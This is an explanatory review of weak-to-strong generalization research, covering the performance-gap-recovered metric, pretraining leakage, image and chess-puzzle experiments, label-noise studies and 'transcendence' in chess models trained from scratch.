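# Weak-to-Strong Generalization on Tasks Requiring Skills Absent from Pretraining

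## What is being asked, and how is it tested?

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a capable model trained on a less capable model's faulty answers can become more accurate than the less capable model. Most of the research concerns large language models, which developers train in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In finetuning, which is much shorter, it trains on examples of a particular task, each with a label that gives the answer. In weak-to-strong research, a smaller model supplies these labels, and some of them are wrong.

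Interest in the effect comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the kinds of output that rate well. The method depends on raters who can tell good outputs from bad. If a system far more skilled than any human programmer wrote a million lines of code, nobody could check them reliably, and human raters would be in roughly the position of a small model supervising a large one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) proposed studying small models that supervise large ones as a stand-in for this problem, and they found the effect with almost every pair of models they tried.

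Their explanation was that the large model had already learned the skill in pretraining, so the labels only had to elicit it. That leaves open the harder question of what happens when the model learned only part of the skill in pretraining, or none of it.

### Three training runs and a ratio

This experiment needs a small model, a large model, and a task for which the experimenters know the correct answers. For language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half. They finetuned the small model on one half with correct labels, which made it the weak supervisor, and recorded its predictions on the other half. Those predictions, including the errors, are the weak labels. They then finetuned the large model on the weak labels to produce the strong student. This step is called naive finetuning when it uses the ordinary training loss alone. They also finetuned the large model on correct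 labels, and its accuracy after that training is the strong ceiling.

The comparison of the three accuracies on held-out test data gives the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%. The student gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. A student that scores 57% has a PGR of −0.1.

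Burns and colleagues ran this comparison on models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language datasets converted to yes/no questions, PGR exceeded 0.2 even with very weak supervisors and often exceeded 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, where the model had to name the best move, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. The effect was weakest in reward modeling, where the model predicts which chatbot reply a person will prefer.

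### The elicitation argument

It is not obvious why any of these numbers should be positive. Naive finetuning trains the student to reproduce the weak labels, including the mistakes. With unlimited data and a close enough fit, the student would copy its supervisor exactly and PGR would be zero. For PGR to be positive, something must lead the student to correct some of its supervisor's mistakes instead of copying them.

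Burns and colleagues argue that the student already has the relevant skill from pretraining. They reason that a model that can write complicated code should also carry information about whether the code does what the user asked for. The supervisor therefore does not need to teach the task. Its labels, which are right more often than wrong, only need to indicate which of the student's existing skills the task calls for. Once the student applies that skill, it can also get right the cases that its supervisor got wrong. This kind of training is elicitation, and the skill it brings out is a latent competence.

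Some of their measurements fit this account. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the answer from the internal features the large model computes, while keeping the model itself frozen. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, against 82% for full finetuning on correct labels. When the researchers first finetuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe on correct ones, accuracy rose to 78%. Training on faulty labels had therefore made the true answer easier to read from the features. Elicitation should have this effect, but the same rise could occur if the weak labels had helped to build features that were missing before, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

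### Pretraining leakage

The argument depends on the premise that the student already has the competence, and Burns and colleagues warned that their own setup might satisfy this premise too easily. A language model's pretraining text contains many examples of humans doing the same tasks, for instance on internet forums or in slightly different wording. They thought it "highly likely" that simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of their datasets, had appeared in some form in their models' pretraining data. This is called pretraining leakage, meaning that the student has already seen the test task, or something close to it, during pretraining. Leakage could make the results too optimistic as a guide to superhuman systems, whose most important skills might never have been demonstrated by humans and might be harder to elicit.

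The chess experiment shows how much leakage can affect the interpretation of a result. The pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 or higher (a good club standard). The moves in these games were often not the best ones, so the puzzles did not simply repeat the pretraining data. Even so, the large models could solve a fair number of puzzles without any finetuning. In some cases, a student with a much weaker supervisor ended up less accurate than a model of the same size before any finetuning. The PGR formula does not include the student's starting accuracy, so PGR does not reflect this loss, which can occur even when the student beats its supervisor.

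### Four degrees of absence

"Absent from pretraining" can mean several things, and experiments and theorems on the subject differ mainly in which meaning they address.

In the mildest case, the model can already do the task with the right prompt but doesn't do it by default. Burns and colleagues compared finetuning with prompting on seven of their language tasks. For the largest models, a prompt with five worked examples was competitive with finetuning on many of these tasks. A skill that five examples can elicit is hardly missing, so a high PGR on such a task is little evidence of what weak labels could do if the model lacked the skill.

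A model can also represent a concept without having a name for it. A vision model trained only on unlabelled photographs has never been given the label "terrier" and cannot be prompted for it. Its features may still place terriers close together and apart from other dogs, so that a linear probe can find the category once labels are provided. Burns and colleagues tested this case by using AlexNet, an older image classifier, to supervise image models trained with the self-supervised method DINO, and the students outperformed AlexNet.

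Further along, the model represents the ingredients of the task but not the combination the task requires. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) formalizes this case. An input is a list of *d* numbers, and the correct answer on the target task depends on a single direction in that *d*-dimensional space, meaning one particular weighted sum of the numbers. The student has learned from pretraining which smaller subspace, of dimension *s*, contains the direction, but not the direction itself. If *d* is 10,000 and *s* is 100, a random direction in the whole space typically has an overlap of about 0.01 with the target, on a scale where 1 means identical, while a random direction in the right subspace has an overlap of about 0.1. The student still has to find the combination, but it searches a much smaller space and starts from a stronger signal. In the main theorem,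 the number of training steps grows with *s* and does not depend on *d*.

The extreme case is a strong model with random weights and no pretraining. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) assumes no pretraining prior for its strong model, as Awano and Suzuki point out. It proves that such a student, when trained on a limited number of weak labels, either comes close to the best possible accuracy or fits its supervisor's errors and loses accuracy as a result. The student still has an advantage over its supervisor because its architecture suits the task. Some network of the strong type makes no errors on the task, while every network of the weak type makes a sizeable share.

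Placing a real language model on this scale is difficult. If the developer keeps the pretraining data closed, outsiders cannot search it for the task. Even Burns and colleagues, at the company that trained the models, stated their suspicion about SciQ only as a likelihood. They also replaced the dataset names in their plots with random numbers for confidentiality, so a reader cannot check whether the tasks most open to leakage had the highest PGR. Testing the model's behaviour does not settle the matter either. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent capability and an absent one can produce identical performance before finetuning. Claims of strict absence are therefore safest for networks whose whole training history the experimenters control, and these tend to be small networks or mathematical models.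 For a large commercial model, experimenters can usually claim at most that a skill was probably rare in pretraining.

### What happens to PGR when the skill is missing

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper that defines PGR using prediction error instead of accuracy, notes that PGR usually falls between 0 and 1 because, in practice, the student performs better than its supervisor but worse than the ceiling. This pattern comes from experiments on pretrained models and requires a ceiling well above the supervisor, which a large model without the relevant skill may not have.

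*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that the strong ceiling, meaning the strong model trained on correct labels, can score worse than the weak supervisor. In its setup, the strong model must find one target direction in a space of very many dimensions. If the model starts at random, its overlap with the target shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, and in the limit that the theorem considers, training on correct labels fails to increase it. The weak supervisor is assumed to keep a fixed positive overlap however large the space becomes, so it scores better. This result covers one idealised model in a limit, and a network with more data or an easier task could well avoid the failure. It does show that using a larger model does not guarantee a ceiling above the supervisor's score.

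When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small, small differences in student accuracy change PGR a lot. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 61%, a student at 62% has a PGR of 2, and a student at 59% has a PGR of −1. Measurement error alone can produce swings of this size. Burns and colleagues scored their chess models on 5,000 puzzles, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points at 60% accuracy. An error of that size in the student's score moves PGR by about 0.02 when the gap is 30 points, and by 0.7 when it is one point.

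If the ceiling falls below the supervisor, the sign of the ratio is also misleading. With the supervisor at 60% and the ceiling at 55%, a student at 58% has a PGR of 0.4, which looks like partial success even though the student is worse than its supervisor. A student at 65% is better than its supervisor but has a PGR of −1. For absent skills, the three accuracies are more informative than the ratio. *Discrepancies are Virtue* also offers the outperforming ratio, which leaves out the ceiling and compares the student with the same strong model finetuned directly on whatever correct labels are available. A value below 1 means direct finetuning would have been the better choice.

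### What the ceiling contains

Even where the ceiling is comfortably high, its meaning changes as the skill becomes less familiar, because training on correct labels can teach a model new things as well as elicit what it already knows. For chess, Burns and colleagues finetuned on 50,000 puzzles, which is ample material for learning something new about the game. They first described the ceiling as corresponding, intuitively, to "everything the strong model knows". The conference version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the model "applying its full capabilities to the task". Both descriptions treat the run on correct labels as pure elicitation.

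In the earlier hypothetical example, with accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90%, suppose the large model's prior competence could take it to at most 75%, and the last 15 points of the ceiling come from new learning. The weak labels have then elicited all of that prior competence, but PGR is still only 0.5. PGR would also be 0.5 if the model had been capable of 90% from the start and the weak labels had elicited half of the 30-point gap. Improving the result would require giving the model more knowledge in the first case and a better elicitation method in the second.

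Accuracy cannot show whether training taught a model a new skill or drew out one it already had. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure that might, called excess description length. It adds up the model's loss on each training label just before the model trains on that label, then subtracts the loss the finished model would have on the same number of fresh examples. The result is the amount of usable information, in bits, that the model absorbed from the labels. Suppose two models start at chance on a yes/no task, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and finish 1,000 examples later with a loss of 0.1 bits. The first stays at chance for 20 examples and then drops straight to its final loss, so it has absorbed 20 × 0.9 = 18 bits. The second improves at an even pace throughout, so its loss averages 0.45 bits above its final value and it has absorbed about 1,000 × 0.45 = 450 bits. Both end with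 the same loss, but the first looks like a model that only needed to be told which task it was facing.

*Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models of several families and sizes and reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, in many cases a few bits from a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and its fully finetuned version. So on familiar tasks, much of the ceiling probably comes from knowledge the model already had, as Burns and colleagues supposed. When pretraining has covered less of a task, more of the ceiling must come from the correct labels, and there is less reason to expect weak labels to reach it.

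## Have strong students beaten weak supervisors on tasks they were never shown?

Strong students have beaten weak supervisors on a task for which they had never seen a label, most clearly in image recognition. But the students in the image experiment already had most of what the task required. In chess, the other main test, it is hard to tell how much of what they needed the students already had. The effect is best known from language benchmarks, which provide the least evidence about missing skills.

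### Language benchmarks

The 22 datasets that Burns and colleagues used range from ethics and everyday reasoning to the sentiment of tweets. PGR rose with the size of the supervisor and with the size of the student. The research organisation EleutherAI repeated the experiment on 25 datasets, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model as the supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the student. The student beat its supervisor on 21 of them. On the other four, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly, which left no gap to recover.

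EleutherAI also tried to increase the gain by training a fresh student on the first student's labels, dropping examples on which a probe disagreed with the supervisor, and changing the loss to reward confident predictions. Burns and colleagues had used a confidence loss of this kind to raise median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with their smallest supervisor and largest student. At EleutherAI's smaller scale, none of the changes helped consistently. Its researchers suggest that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks.

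The strong model already performs well on tasks like these before any weak-to-strong training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports the student's pre-finetuning accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks, three of which (SciQ, OpenBookQA and Social IQa) are also among the 22. The supervisor, OLMo2-1B, averaged 43.1%, while the student, OLMo2-13B, averaged 73.8% with no finetuning, 74.7% after naive finetuning on weak labels and 81.2% after finetuning on correct ones. PGR is 0.83, even though the weak labels added less than one percentage point to the student's accuracy. With a pair of Qwen3 models, finetuning on weak labels raised the student's accuracy more, from 79.4% to 86.0%, but the supervisor scored only 52.6%, so most of the student's lead again predated finetuning.

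Some of this starting accuracy may come from overlap between the test items and the pretraining data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the developer's report on the family that includes EleutherAI's student, found similar text in the pretraining data for 55% of test items in PiQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, and 21% of those in OpenBookQA, which consists of school science questions. It estimates that this overlap adds about 8 points to the models' PiQA scores and about 3 to their OpenBookQA scores. Both benchmarks are among the 22, although EleutherAI set aside OpenBookQA and three others. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) also found substantial overlap with PiQA and HellaSwag, another of the 22, in both the Llama 1 corpus and the Pile, a public collection of training text.

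Testing the model before finetuning does not rule out contamination. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) tracked the effect of leaked test items throughout the training of Qwen2.5 and Gemma3 models. Leaks whose effect had faded by the end of pretraining raised scores by up to 4 points after finetuning. Weak-to-strong training is a form of finetuning, so it could have the same effect. Newer models are not clearly less contaminated, since *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models can reproduce whole benchmark questions and their reference answers. The same uncertainty applies to follow-up work that keeps the original set-up, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), in which GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B supervise Qwen-14B.

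Leakage does not necessarily inflate PGR, because the ceiling model was pretrained on the same text as the student. But it does change what a high PGR means, since a student that overrides its supervisor with a memorized answer has learned nothing about the task from the weak labels.

### Images without labels

Burns and colleagues ran their 2023 experiment with AlexNet and DINO as a proof of concept for the case where pretraining contains no human answers. AlexNet, the supervisor, picks the correct category from ImageNet's 1,000 for 56.6% of photographs. It labelled 40,000 photographs, so about 17,000 of the labels were probably wrong.

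The students were networks pretrained with DINO, which teaches a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph. Burns and colleagues froze these networks, trained a linear probe on each one's features using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs, and tested the probes on another 10,000. The student built on ResNet-50, an older network design, reached 60.7% accuracy, and the one built on ViT-B/8, a newer design, reached 64.2%. The ceilings, from probes trained on correct labels for the same 40,000 photographs, were 63.7% and 74.9%, respectively.

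ResNet-50: PGR = (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 4.1 / 7.1 ≈ 0.58

ViT-B/8: PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 0.42

With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each accuracy is about half a point, so chance cannot plausibly explain either gain. The ViT-B/8 student gained almost twice as many points as the other student but has the lower PGR because its ceiling is much higher.

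The 74.9% ceiling for ViT-B/8 may even be too low. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) reports a best ImageNet accuracy of 80.1% for a DINO ViT-B/8 with a trained linear layer. Burns and colleagues trained their probes on only about 40 images per category, which probably explains much of the difference. Against a ceiling of 80.1%, the student's PGR would be about 0.32. The 74.9% ceiling is a fairer test of the weak labels because both probes trained on the same number of images, but 80.1% is closer to the accuracy the features allow.

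*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) replicated the result, again using AlexNet to supervise DINO features but replacing the single probe with a weighted mixture of 100 linear classifiers. Its ViT-B/8 student beat the 64.2% that Burns and colleagues reported in 2023, so part of their shortfall came from how they trained the probe. On both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, students that disagreed more with AlexNet's labels were more accurate.

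Burns and colleagues conclude that the experiment is free of pretraining leakage, which is true in the sense that no one had given the DINO networks a category label. The networks could still have had the skill, however. Training a linear probe changes only how much weight it gives to each of the network's features. If the frozen features did not already separate terriers from other dogs, no set of labels could make the probe do it. The ceiling of 74.9% therefore measures how well DINO had learned to sort ImageNet's categories without labels. Burns and colleagues take a similar view, and describe the students' knowledge of the task as latent.

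The choice of pretraining images probably helped too. The standard DINO networks learned from ImageNet's training photographs, without the labels. People had collected those photographs category by category, so the networks saw many examples of the kinds of object in the later test.

The frozen features may also explain why the students could correct AlexNet. In a separate experiment on SciQ science questions, Burns and colleagues trained probes on a language model's features and varied the kind of mistake in the labels. When the supervisor was a probe that used a subset of the student's own features, the student could reproduce its mistakes and improved very little on it. When they instead flipped correct labels at random to give the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. AlexNet's mistakes probably fall between these cases. They follow patterns, but the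 patterns depend on AlexNet's features, so a probe on DINO's features can copy them only in part.

Later work on images has looked for better training methods. *Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an adjustable loss function and reports that its students outperformed strong models finetuned on whole datasets. A better loss makes fuller use of what a student can represent. Testing whether weak labels can supply a missing visual concept would require a category that the frozen features cannot separate and a student whose features can change during training.

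### Chess puzzles

Chess comes closer to a skill that pretraining covered only in part, since the models were trained on games by good club players, who often missed the best move. Burns and colleagues wrote each puzzle as the list of moves leading to the position, the same format as the pretraining games, so the students had already seen the notation and much competent play. Some puzzles may also overlap directly with the pretraining games, because lichess.org draws its puzzles from real games, and a player in the original game may well have found the winning move.

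In these 2023 chess results, PGR for a given supervisor fell as the student grew, the opposite of the trend on the language tasks. With the smallest supervisors, student accuracy stayed roughly flat across student sizes. Larger students disagreed with their supervisors more often on both chess and language tasks, but on chess the extra disagreement brought little extra accuracy.

Some chess students trained by very weak supervisors ended up below their starting accuracy, and the same may have happened in mathematics. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues used Gemma3-1B to supervise Llama3.1-8B on competition problems, the student's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 43.0%, slightly below the supervisor's 43.5%. Training on correct labels instead raised the student's accuracy to 51.7%. The test had only 500 problems, so the drop may be noise, but there was no sign of a gain.

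Burns and colleagues got better chess results by bootstrapping, which replaces one large step from supervisor to student with several small ones. The supervisor labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which labelled puzzles for a still larger one, which labelled puzzles for the final student. Each step used 50,000 new puzzles. Accuracy kept rising with student size where direct training had levelled off. The chain used no correct labels beyond those that had trained the first supervisor, so the improvement must have come from what the intermediate models had already learned or could infer from faulty labels. Prior learning is the more likely source, since those models had been trained on the same games. Bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks in preliminary tests, and not at all on reward modeling.

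They also finetuned models on easy puzzles with only correct solutions, capping the difficulty rating at values between 800 and 1300, and tested them on the full range. The ratings come from lichess.org, which treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the person and the puzzle. Finetuning raised average accuracy, and the improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 or higher, the models did no better than before finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

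This suggests that good supervision on easy cases may not carry over to hard ones. The models may have lacked the skill for the hardest puzzles, or finetuning may have taught them to expect the kind of solution that easy puzzles have. The ratings are also an imperfect measure of difficulty for the models, because they reflect how hard people find the whole sequence of moves, while the models had to find only the first move.

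### Chess with open models

Uzunoğlu and colleagues have since tested two families of open models on chess puzzles. All the models scored 0.0% before finetuning. The smallest model in each family became the supervisor after brief training on 10,000 correctly labelled puzzles, and each student then trained on 50,000 of the supervisor's labels. The researchers measure recovery from the student's starting accuracy of zero, which gives higher figures than PGR. The PGR values below use the researchers' accuracies but take the supervisor's score as the baseline.

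| Supervisor (accuracy) | Student | After weak labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B (28.5%) | OLMo2-1B | 34.7% | 37.7% | 0.67 |
| OLMo2-1B (28.5%) | OLMo2-7B | 37.0% | 52.9% | 0.35 |
| OLMo2-1B (28.5%) | OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 54.5% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | Qwen3-0.6B | 10.6% | 14.9% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1% | 23.0% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 36.3% | 0.68 |
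| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 37.0% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 39.9% | 0.95 |

In the last row, about 93% of the supervisor's moves were wrong, but the student still solved 38.1% of the puzzles, nearly as many as after training on correct moves. The OLMo2 models look more like the 2023 models, in that the two larger students had a lower PGR than the smallest.

A starting score of 0.0% does not prove that the skill was absent, so the Qwen3 results do not prove that weak labels can teach it. The untrained models often failed to write a valid move, which earns no points however much chess a model has learned. A student that had picked up some chess in pretraining could learn the answer format from the supervisor's labels, even wrong ones, and then use that chess to choose its moves.

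The number of examples the models needed suggests real learning, though not decisively. With correct labels, Qwen3-4B solved 1.6% of puzzles after training on 1,000 examples, 4.0% after 5,000 and 28.4% after 10,000. That is far more data than elicitation usually takes on familiar tasks. However, the models trained in batches of 128, so one pass through 5,000 puzzles gave them only about 40 updates. They may have needed more updates just to learn the format, however much they already knew about chess.

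Students the same size as their supervisors also gained 6.2 points in the OLMo2 family and 3.7 points in the Qwen3 family, with no advantage in size or pretraining. The supervisors had trained on fewer puzzles than the students, so their scores probably understate what models of their size can do. Some of the larger students' gains may therefore come from longer training.

The Qwen3 ceilings are not firm limits either. Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a filter that uses the supervisor's internal features to predict which of its moves are right, and trained students only on the moves it rated most reliable. Qwen3-14B then reached 44.1%, and 48.2% when they combined the filter with a chain of intermediate models, well above the 39.9% it reached with correct labels for randomly chosen puzzles. With 48.2% as the ceiling, the PGR in the last row would be 0.76. The filter had learned from correctly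 labelled puzzles, so these scores do not show what weak labels can achieve alone.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues did much of their analysis on chess to avoid worries about contamination, but they report no search of the pretraining data for games or puzzles. Their prompts describe the board as a list of pieces, so word-for-word recall is unlikely, but the models could still have learned from chess games and puzzle solutions on the web. Such a search should be possible for OLMo2, because its pretraining data is public. *Gaperon* (2025) used a public search tool to search pretraining collections for questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and traced some to a website whose text is in OLMo2's training mix.

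A search can find copied puzzles, but measuring how much chess a student model learned from the rest of its training data requires control over its training history. Researchers have gained this control by training chess models from scratch on games they selected and by starting weak-to-strong training from different points in a model's pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses synthetic data to set the quality of pretraining directly.

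## Can a student with no prior knowledge average away its supervisors' mistakes?

A student with no prior knowledge of a task can become more accurate than the labels it trains on if the mistakes in those labels are random. Over many similar examples, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones and the student learns the majority answer. This requires no pretraining. It stops working when the mistakes follow a pattern the student can learn, as a single weak supervisor's mistakes usually do, at least in part.

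### Random and concentrated errors

Suppose a supervisor labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 30% of them wrong, with every review equally likely to be mislabeled. In any large group of similar reviews, about 70% of the labels are correct. The student minimizes the ordinary training loss by giving the correct answer a probability of 0.7. Since that is above one half, the student answers correctly every time. The majority label is right 84% of the time with 5 similar reviews and 98% of the time with 25, so with enough data the student's accuracy approaches 100%. If the ceiling is also 100%, its PGR approaches 1.

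To average away its supervisors' mistakes, the student must group reviews in a way that tracks sentiment, but it doesn't need any prior knowledge of film reviews. A network that could only group reviews by length would average positive and negative ones together and learn nothing useful. Without pretraining, the ability to form useful groups has to come from the network's architecture or from the labels.

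Now suppose the supervisor still gets 30% of reviews wrong, but these are exactly the reviews that contain a negation, such as "not bad at all". Because every label in this group is wrong, more examples only reinforce the error. With enough data, a student flexible enough to detect negations will copy the error. It then scores 70%, the same as its supervisor, and PGR is 0.

Training can even produce a student that makes more errors than its supervisor. If negated reviews are half of the data and the supervisor misreads 60% of them, its error rate is again 30%. A student that can spot negations, but cannot tell which negated reviews the supervisor misreads, learns the supervisor's majority answer and gets the whole group wrong, which gives it an accuracy of 50% and a PGR of −0.67. If negated reviews are three quarters of the data and the supervisor misreads 40% of them, the error rate is still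 30%, but the majority answer is right and the student corrects every mistake.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the correct label is the most common one within each group of inputs that the student can distinguish from the rest. An error that looks random to one student may be predictable to another that can make finer distinctions between inputs.

### Evidence from research on label noise

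Years before the work on weak-to-strong generalization, researchers showed that neural networks can learn despite many random label errors. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained standard image classifiers on handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. About 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 expected by chance. A convolutional network, a design suited to images, still reached 91% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. A perceptron, a much simpler network, reached only 40%, so how well a student can average away errors depends heavily on its architecture.

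Noisier labels also require more data. To reach 90% accuracy, the convolutional network needed 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels per correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. The full training set, including randomly labeled examples, grew from 22,000 to 510,000.

Rolnick and colleagues also biased the wrong labels towards particular digits. As the majority argument predicts, accuracy held up as long as the correct label was at least slightly more likely than any other. But the wrong label could depend on the digit shown but not on anything else about the image, so no test concentrated the errors on a recognisable kind of image. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) later proved a robustness guarantee for cases where every wrong label is equally likely, and left input-dependent errors for future work.

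*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) studies label errors that depend on the input. In theory, with ten classes and uniformly random errors, an ideal classifier tolerates noise in up to 90% of labels. The limit drops to 50% if all the errors in a class go to the same wrong label. When the errors depended on the input, a small neural network could lose significant accuracy with only 10% or 20% of labels wrong. Errors did the most harm on the clearest examples, far from the boundary between classes. A weak supervisor is more likely to fail on ambiguous examples, so this worst case is probably not typical. But Burns and colleagues say that the errors in their weak labels depend on the input and are much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

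### Changing the pattern of errors

In Burns and colleagues' SciQ probe experiment, students gained much more from labels with random errors than from labels with errors they could reproduce. The researchers also tested a mixture of the two by taking a probe that used the first 300 of a language model's internal features and flipping some of its labels at random. Students that used all the features recovered only to about the accuracy of the original probe, because they removed the added noise but kept the probe's own mistakes.

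Noise of this kind can inflate PGR. Suppose the original probe is 80% accurate. Flipping 20% of its labels at random lowers their accuracy to 68%. If the student returns to 80% and the ceiling is 90%, PGR is 12/22, or about 0.55. Measured against the original probe, it is 0. PGR can therefore be positive even when the student has only learned to repeat its supervisor's answers more consistently than the supervisor gave them.

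In another test, Burns and colleagues built several sets of labels with exactly the same error rate as a real weak supervisor. They took correct labels and flipped those for random questions, the longest or shortest questions, the questions where the strong ceiling model was least confident, or the questions it answered correctly with most confidence. The results varied widely across these sets.

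The kind of error also affected the course of training. With random errors, the student often improved throughout, while with a real weak supervisor it often improved at first and then began to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Copying began much sooner when the errors fell on the longest questions, which are very easy to recognise. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have given a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, but finding that moment required correct labels.

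In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's answers trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the answer and asked what the model thought. With naive finetuning, average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, though a few tasks still showed a real gain.

These students were large pretrained models that had outperformed their supervisors on the original versions of the same tasks. Their latent competence apparently wasn't enough to keep them from copying the supervisor's mistakes once its answers were the easiest thing to learn. A student without that competence would have been even less likely to give a different answer.

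### Chess models that beat their teachers

The clearest case of a student with no pretraining that surpasses its sources comes from chess. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models from scratch on the games of players below a chosen rating, and some of the models became stronger than any of those players. The researchers use "transcendence" for any case in which a model earns a higher average reward than the best of the experts who produced its data:

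reward(model) > highest reward(expert)

The mathematical analysis of transcendence assumes unlimited data, with a randomly chosen expert answering each input. A model that fits this data perfectly learns the average of the experts' behaviour. If 30% of the experts' moves in some position are knight moves, the model plays a knight move there 30% of the time. Its expected reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's reward, so simple imitation never produces transcendence in this setting.

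Temperature, the setting that controls how a model picks from its predicted probabilities, changes this. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with the probability it predicted. At a temperature close to 0, it almost always picks the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

Suppose three players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise make a favourite blunder, different for each of them. In the combined data, the best move appears 40% of the time and each blunder 20%. At temperature 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do. At temperatures near 0, it plays the best move every time. But if all three players favour the same blunder, that blunder makes up 60% of the data, and the low-temperature model plays it every time, which is worse than any of the players.

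Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature is enough for transcendence in two idealised cases. In the first, a single expert chooses at random with some fixed probability and otherwise gives the best answer. In the second, each of several specialists is perfect on their own kind of input and guesses on the rest. With five specialists and ten possible answers, averaging their answers gives the correct one a probability of 28% (20% from the specialist who knows it and 8% from the others' guesses) and each wrong one 8%. If the five kinds of input are equally common, every specialist scores 28% overall, while a model at a temperature near 0 scores 100%.

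The chess models, called ChessFormers, had 50 million parameters and learned from human games played on lichess.org in 2023. The training data contained only the written moves and results, with no picture of the board, rules or player ratings. The researchers trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500, then rated each model from 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500.

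The models' moves fit the voting explanation. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The model seems to have gained mostly by avoiding blunders at critical moments, where different players make different mistakes.

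The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger players' moves varied too little. In positions that occurred often enough to measure, the variety of moves fell as the rating cap rose. Informally, they say a 1000-rated player may resemble a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. The evidence comes from only three datasets and leaves out most middlegame positions, which rarely repeat. Both successful models levelled off near 1500, so the failure could also reflect a limit on what a model of this size can learn from written moves.

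The ChessFormers had no chess knowledge to elicit, unlike the students in the chess-puzzle experiments, which had seen club games in pretraining. Everything the ChessFormers knew came from the players they went on to beat, so a student can surpass its supervisors without prior competence. However, the gain came from removing the supervisors' errors, which Zhang and colleagues state is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

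### Denoising, selection and generalization

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three routes to transcendence. One is voting, which the paper calls skill denoising. Another is skill selection, in which the model learns each topic mainly from the experts who know it. The third is skill generalization, in which the model combines what different experts know to answer questions that none of them could answer.

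To test these routes, the researchers built a network of about 54,500 facts about 25,000 fictional people, places and things. They gave each simulated expert a partly wrong version of the facts and had it write short paragraphs based on that version. They then finetuned pretrained language models on the paragraphs. The models already knew English but could not have learned the facts in pretraining, because the facts were invented.

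Skill denoising requires experts who write about the same topics and make independent errors. In the hardest case that Abreu and colleagues describe, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts. A GPT-2 model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The correct name could still be the most common answer because the experts' wrong answers were spread across many names.

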